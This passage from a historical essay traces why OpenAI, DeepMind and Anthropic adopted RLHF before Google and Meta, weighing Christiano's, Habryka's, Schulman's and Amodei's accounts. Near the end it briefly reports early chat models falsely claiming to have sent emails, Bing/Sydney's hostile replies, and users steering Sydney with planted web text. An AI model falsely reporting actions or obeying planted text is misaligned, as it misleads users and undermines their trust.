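| Good/bad marks, to choose among replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad marks, to pick replies to train on | 36.4 | Not tested by people |
| Good/bad marks, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Good/bad marks and corrections to each step, with DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

The method in the sixth row is the closest either company came to RLHF. The researchers trained a reward model on the good and bad marks, had the chatbot write several replies to each message, and trained it to imitate the reply the reward model scored highest. This method lacked only RLHF's reinforcement learning algorithm and its penalty for drifting from the original model. It gained about 3 points, but the average rating for a whole conversation fell from 3.09 to 2.83 out of 5.

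This was a weak test, because the reward model had 311 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as InstructGPT's, and learned from judgments of single responses instead of comparisons. But someone at Meta in 2022 would reasonably have concluded from these results that it was better to ask people for corrections, even if a correction takes a worker longer than a click.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

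Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) did draw that conclusion in *BlenderBot 3*. They started from OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3, and fine-tuned it on many public dialogue datasets and the corrections from Xu and colleagues' study. They also gave the model a long-term memory of what the user had told it. Workers marked 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with a few examples in its prompt. The corrections came from conversations with much smaller models, so the result also showed that such data remains useful for larger ones.

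Meta compared BlenderBot 3 with InstructGPT on questions about current events. Raters found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%. They rated the two equally truthful and found InstructGPT more sensible in 57% of pairs. InstructGPT had no search engine, so the first two results are weak evidence of how training affected the models.

By this time Meta's researchers knew about RLHF. They cited both InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, and mentioned ranking possible replies as one way to collect feedback. Much as OpenAI had with InstructGPT, they kept training on ordinary text during fine-tuning to limit the loss of abilities, but they did not use reinforcement learning.

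Meta's team had a different plan for improving its chatbot, arguing that paying crowdworkers doesn't scale and may not reflect what real users want. The team put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and promised to release the conversations of users who agreed. The early feedback was sparse and noisy. Users gave a thumbs-up to 4% of the 175B model's messages. Crowdworkers who checked a sample of the public's messages judged 31% of them bad, and 42% of those were rude or inappropriate. The team developed ways to filter out trolls, but the released model had not yet been trained on data from its public users.

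### Ratings as training data before 2020

Researchers at universities and other companies had been training language systems on human ratings for years before any of these assistants. Machine translation was a natural place to start because professional translations are expensive, but a bilingual person can often judge a translation quickly.

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) trained a translation system with "bandit" feedback, meaning that the system received a score for each translation it produced but no correct translation. The scores came from a program that simulated human raters. The training algorithm was a version of A2C, which DeepMind later used for Sparrow.

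Julia Kreutzer and colleagues replaced simulated feedback with feedback from people. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), they used five-star ratings that eBay's customers had given to translations on the site. The ratings were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, although evidence from customers' searches did help. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they gathered more careful ratings of 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The translations improved modestly. This method had every part of RLHF except the penalty for drifting from the original model, a year before OpenAI applied RLHF to text. Kreutzer and colleagues also found ratings on a five-point scale easier to learn from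 than comparisons, whereas Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI abandoned ratings.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues, whose penalty for drifting OpenAI borrowed, had used it to generate music before trying it on chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), they trained chatbots on stored conversations and inferred the reward from people's reactions, such as the sentiment of their messages. The penalty kept the language plausible, while the reward made it more polite and cheerful. In the follow-up, *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people rated the models with the penalty significantly higher than the alternatives.

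In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Florian Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 summaries and trained a summariser to maximise it. They had German public research funding and cited Kreutzer's work. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had 64,832 comparisons of summaries.

None of this led to a general assistant, mostly because the models were too limited. Kreutzer's system could translate and Böhm's could summarise, but no amount of feedback would have made either answer a question about tides. Human feedback works best at bringing out abilities that a model already has, and models had little general ability before GPT-3 in 2020. The academic groups also had only hundreds or thousands of ratings, and they aimed to do well at one task.

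Other groups also used reinforcement learning from human ratings, and OpenAI learned part of its method from published research. OpenAI was unusual in having both a large general language model and a budget for labelers. Google and Meta had both by 2022 too, which makes their choices harder to explain.

### When the two companies adopted RLHF

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, having trained it with rejection sampling and PPO (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). It is less certain when Google, outside DeepMind, began training assistants with human feedback. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, and in July Touvron and colleagues listed Bard with ChatGPT and Claude as products heavily tuned to human preferences, but did not say which algorithm Google had used.

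DeepMind and Anthropic published their first systems trained with RLHF 18 and 19 months after OpenAI's summarization paper of September 2020. Google took perhaps 30 months and Meta 34, and by then both companies had ChatGPT as an example.

None of the 14 early authors is on the Llama 2 paper, but four people who had worked on BlenderBot 3 are. This is good evidence that a capable lab could learn the method from published work, given time and a reason to do so, though far more had been published by 2023 than by 2020.

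### How much the comparison can bear

The simplest explanation is that the labs shared the goal, but reinforcement learning came first where the early authors worked. At least four other factors could produce the same pattern.

The most serious explanation for why Google did not use reinforcement learning is that supervised methods may have seemed good enough. Thoppilan and colleagues were pleased with their results from ratings that made up less than 0.001% of the training data, and planned to collect many more. The experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind partly support their view, because choosing among many answers helped WebGPT and GopherCite more than reinforcement learning did. Google had in effect adopted this stronger half of the method. It also had FLAN, a model trained to follow instructions, although labelers at OpenAI much preferred InstructGPT.

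But WebGPT's researchers ran reinforcement learning and found that it added little, while Google's and Meta's researchers reported no such trial. People who had already made the method work on summaries had more reason to try it than others did. So the explanations based on supervised methods and on shared staff don't fully compete, since experience affects what a team thinks is worth trying.

The labs also had different priorities. Google wanted a good conversationalist, and in one demonstration LaMDA spoke as Mount Everest. Meta wanted open research on learning from the public, while OpenAI had customers who sent it tasks. These differences probably explain much about which data each lab collected. Caution explains less, because although it may have delayed Google's release of a chatbot, it is no reason to prefer one training algorithm to another, and Meta released a public chatbot three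 months before ChatGPT.

Google also had some access to the early authors, since Shane Legg and Geoffrey Irving worked at DeepMind, which Alphabet owned along with Google. Thoppilan and colleagues cite the 2021 paper by Kenton, Irving and others at DeepMind, which discusses learning a reward from human feedback. Ideas also passed from Google to DeepMind, since Sparrow's rules resemble LaMDA's safety objectives. Access to these colleagues may not have been enough without having them on the team, or DeepMind may have had little to pass on, since it had not published an assistant trained with RLHF when LaMDA appeared.

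Finally, there are only five labs. Suppose that three of the five were going to use reinforcement learning early, for reasons unconnected with staff. The chance that they would be exactly the three with early authors on their teams is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{5}{3}} = \frac{1}{10}$$

That is suggestive at best and overstates the evidence. The three labs are not independent cases, because Anthropic's founders came together from OpenAI and DeepMind had helped to invent the method. Staff may also have joined because of the research plans, as Irving perhaps did at DeepMind.

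## What participants say, and whether it would have happened anyway

Five labs are too few to show what the others would have done if OpenAI had never worked on human feedback. Some of the people involved have given their own answers, with details that the papers leave out. These people disagree about how much the early work mattered.

### Christiano's history

The fullest account is Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Christiano was answering some people in AI safety who argued that RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable.

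Christiano first wrote about the idea of training on human judgements in 2015. Most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on such expensive judgements was impractical. He was mainly interested in more ambitious schemes, in which AI systems help people judge, but those also depend on expensive judgements, so the simple version had to work first.

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered starting with simulated feedback, where a program answers in place of a person. Dario Amodei, then his manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing, and the 2017 paper followed. That summer Christiano and Alec Radford, who later built GPT-1, tried the method on a language model. They used an LSTM, the standard neural network for text before the transformer, and the results did not look good enough to scale up.

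Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right area to work on. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. Irving started a larger team that year, and it finished its first project in 2019. The team had to build much of its own software for large models while colleagues were still building GPT-2.

After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which wrote the 2020 summarization paper. Christiano describes that paper as polishing the earlier result until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying the method to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT.

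Christiano co-wrote all three early papers and ran the team for part of the period, so was well placed to know what happened, and the dates in the post fit the publications. But Christiano left OpenAI nearly two years before ChatGPT's release and knew less about how the company built it. The post also defends Christiano's own work. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano deserves less of the blame, though also less of the credit.

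OpenAI tried training a language model on human feedback in 2017, but the trial failed, and it didn't have a model good enough to make the idea work until two years later. The timing therefore depended partly on progress in language models, which any lab could follow once it was public.

### What Amodei and Schulman remember

In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that RLHF had not worked on small models like GPT-1, and that OpenAI scaled up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study such techniques. If he is right, human feedback was one reason large language models appeared when they did, and without it the models might also have been weaker.

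Older evidence gives this some support. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed Amodei in 2019, when he had no company of his own to promote, for what became the book *Empire of AI* (2025). He told her the team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". But Hao also reports other motives for GPT-3. Amodei wanted OpenAI to have a long lead over competitors, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Ilya Sutskever wanted to test a hypothesis about scaling. Long extracts from the book appear in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a forum essay whose author says it is not a balanced analysis.

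Amodei now runs a company that argues that work on safety and work on capability can't be separated, and this version of events suits that argument. He also told the interviewer that "myself and Paul Christiano and some of the Anthropic co-founders" had invented RLHF, and his website calls him a "co-inventor". The claim to have invented it is generous, given the older work on learning from human preferences. The group has a much stronger claim to have made the method work with large neural networks. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* attributes RLHF to Amodei and "his future co-founders", which leaves out Christiano, who did not co-found Anthropic.

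John Schulman gave an account of ChatGPT's origins in a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. GPT-2 had not convinced him that language models would change everything, but after GPT-3 he moved his whole team to them, and WebGPT was an early result. People who ask questions usually want to ask follow-ups, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation.

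The team built that version on GPT-3.5, a stronger model that finished training in early 2022, and spent most of the year on it. They tested it with friends and family. They also gave it a browser, but later put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much. GPT-4 finished training that August, and OpenAI's first tuned versions of it followed instructions so well that, as Schulman recalled, people "forgot about chat for a little while". The researchers eventually combined the instruction data with the chat data.

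Schulman saw all this directly. Kara Manke, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, describes him as the leader of the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT.

### The exchange with Habryka

Christiano's post, published soon after ChatGPT, surprised many readers by claiming that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". Its reasons were that imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

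Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Habryka also did not think that somebody else would soon have done the same, since no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between the two releases. Habryka excluded Anthropic because it was "in substantial parts the same employees".

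Christiano replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later", and that doing it early had let people start on the next problem. Christiano thought ChatGPT in particular came from Schulman's team. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, had turned to language models because of GPT-3, and in Christiano's view would have done this "or something else equally good". Christiano thought that if the world had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

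Several of Habryka's premises need correcting. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, so RLHF was far from the only difference between it and GPT-3. The gap was also longer than Habryka said, since OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service in June 2020, 29 months before ChatGPT. A longer gap without imitators strengthens Habryka's argument.

Habryka's point about Anthropic is mostly right. Most of the people who built its assistant were new to the method, but the company's founders came from OpenAI and decided what it would work on, so its work isn't evidence of what a lab would have done without OpenAI's earlier work.

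Christiano's argument about Schulman has a similar weakness. Schulman's WebGPT team took its method from the 2020 summarization paper, so the team Christiano offers as a substitute had learned from the group it was supposed to replace. An expert in reinforcement learning might well have thought of training a language model on a learned reward without that help, but there is no way to tell from the history.

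Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about Schulman's motives. Habryka guessed that Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped the work if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this and said Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman later told Patel that he had been impressed by GPT-3 and wanted to see what the team could do with it, which fits Christiano's view better.

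### Does DeepMind count?

DeepMind had published GopherCite and Sparrow in 2022, which counts against Habryka's claim that no other lab had a pipeline. Habryka later proposed a stricter test, asking for an RLHF team "not directly downstream of your organizational involvement". DeepMind is a weak example by that standard, because its researchers wrote the 2017 paper with Christiano and Irving joined the lab from OpenAI.

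According to Hao's book, Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo from OpenAI. The memo argued for scaling up language models and for the "pure language hypothesis", roughly the idea that training on language alone could lead to general intelligence. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models.

The dating is a little loose, since Hao also writes that Irving's arrival "roughly" coincided with the launch of the GPT-3 service eight months later. Hao does not quote Irving in the passage. But the account matches Christiano's recollection that Irving was the one with conviction about language models, and Christiano had no reason to invent that.

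DeepMind already had its own plan for learning rewards from human feedback but had not yet decided to concentrate on language. Hao credits Irving's memo and the example of GPT-3 with changing this, and both came from OpenAI. If Irving had stayed at OpenAI, DeepMind would still have seen GPT-3 and would probably have built something like Sparrow somewhat later.

DeepMind therefore isn't a fully independent case, although it is good evidence that people outside OpenAI wanted to train models this way. Google (apart from DeepMind) and Meta pass Habryka's test more easily, and neither used reinforcement learning for its 2022 chatbots.

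### Two models from 2022

Christiano's other claim, that imitation worked nearly as well, seems easier to check, because OpenAI sold two closely related models in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Underlying model | How OpenAI used human feedback | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | Not at all | June 2020 |
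| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on the outputs that reviewers rated highest | By March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO against a reward model | November 2022 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuning on instruction and chat data, with reinforcement learning | November 30, 2022 |

Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two models that suggested "real but modest" gains from reinforcement learning. Commenters had mixed impressions. One, who had used OpenAI's models on most working days for a year, had noticed a big improvement from davinci to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. Nobody in the discussion had a controlled test.

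The comparison has two other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed more than the reinforcement learning between the two models, and commenters suggested that it had also given text-davinci-003 extra training on ordinary text. More seriously, text-davinci-002 learned from human feedback as well as by imitation, because people judged its outputs and OpenAI trained it on the ones they liked best. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human feedback, and a small gap between the models does not show that feedback was unnecessary.

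The commenters even argued about whether to call the first method reinforcement learning. If a developer repeatedly generates answers, rates them and trains on the best, the model does move towards higher ratings. But if reviewers only pass or fail each answer, the model stops improving once nearly all its answers pass, because training doesn't distinguish a brilliant answer from an adequate one. A reward model can still score the brilliant answer higher, so reinforcement learning can keep improving the assistant.

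Schulman's view falls between Christiano's and Habryka's. Patel asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to match text it could not have produced itself. He thought outsiders could have gotten "pretty close" with several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, though it would have taken real work. He added that this process "looks a bit more like RL".

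Schulman led the work and had some reason to emphasise its difficulty, which makes his concession more credible. It also narrows Christiano's claim. A developer could probably have managed without PPO, but would still have needed people to repeatedly judge or correct what the model wrote.

### What ChatGPT's success shows

ChatGPT's popularity is weaker evidence about the effect of RLHF than Habryka assumed. Christiano attributed the popularity to easy access, a chat format meant for ordinary users instead of software developers, and the public not knowing how much language models had improved since GPT-3. Text-davinci-002 supports this explanation, because several people who knew both models thought it nearly as good as ChatGPT, yet it had been on sale for about eight months without causing comparable excitement.

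But the chat format also changed the training, so it is hard to separate the method from the product. Schulman told Patel that the older task, completing a text in a helpful way, was poorly defined and confused both the labelers and the model. Labelers already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so their data was more consistent, and the model became better at knowing its own limits.

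Early versions of the chat model would falsely claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples did not mention. This supports Christiano's view that simple methods could fix many obvious faults.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot was evidence for the other side. Bing, also called Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. Relying on another commenter's guess, Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised methods only, and he called the result "economically unviable". If that was right, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

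One commenter answered that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Habryka accepted that poor data might be the cause but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to steer it by planting text for it to find, which ChatGPT's users couldn't do.

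Given these differences, Sydney proves little about training methods, but it does suggest that comparing chatbots' worst answers would be more useful than comparing their average quality. Another commenter guessed that reinforcement learning helps only a little in producing good answers and rather more in avoiding bad ones. That advantage matters to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because it worries most about the worst answers, but ordinary benchmarks or head-to-head comparisons on tame questions could miss it entirely.

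### Sooner or later, or in 2022

There is good evidence for the modest claim that labs would have trained assistants with human feedback sooner or later. Academic groups were already using learned rewards by 2019, and every lab with a large language model had reason to try them.

Whether it would have happened in 2022 is much less certain. In a later interview, summarised in TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman said that a few people "with full hindsight" could have built a model as good as GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, the date depended heavily on what researchers knew and thought worth trying, and a few different decisions could have moved it by years in either direction. But his estimate assumes hindsight, and knowing what would work was most of the problem.

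The answer also depends on which event one supposes did not happen. Suppose first that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and a working chatbot, which Amodei held back partly for fear of setting off a race, as Rajiv Singh recounted in Open Magazine in November 2026. DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022. Assistants trained with RLHF would have existed that year anyway, although the public might have waited longer to use one.

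Christiano and Habryka both tried to estimate how much ChatGPT's release sped up AI progress. Habryka thought it led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable, but was happy to agree once it was clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200–500 billion a year, which made the increase 2–5%. Christiano guessed that without the release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, and Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks. These are rough guesses about AI progress in general, and don't estimate when another lab would have adopted RLHF.

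If instead nobody at OpenAI had worked on human feedback between 2017 and 2020, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant would probably not have been built, and DeepMind's assistant would have come later and might have taken a different form. That leaves Google's and Meta's chatbots in 2022, and neither company seems to have adopted RLHF before it had ChatGPT as an example. On this evidence, somebody would probably still have trained a chatbot on human judgements that year, but one trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning would more likely have come a year or more later.

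The main reason for doing RLHF early was to get started on harder methods such as debate. Christiano had expected interesting results from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but the models turned out to need to be about a hundred times larger. Christiano conceded that this was the most compelling argument that the early work had little effect, because researchers could have waited for somebody else to do RLHF and meanwhile worked on something that suited smaller models.
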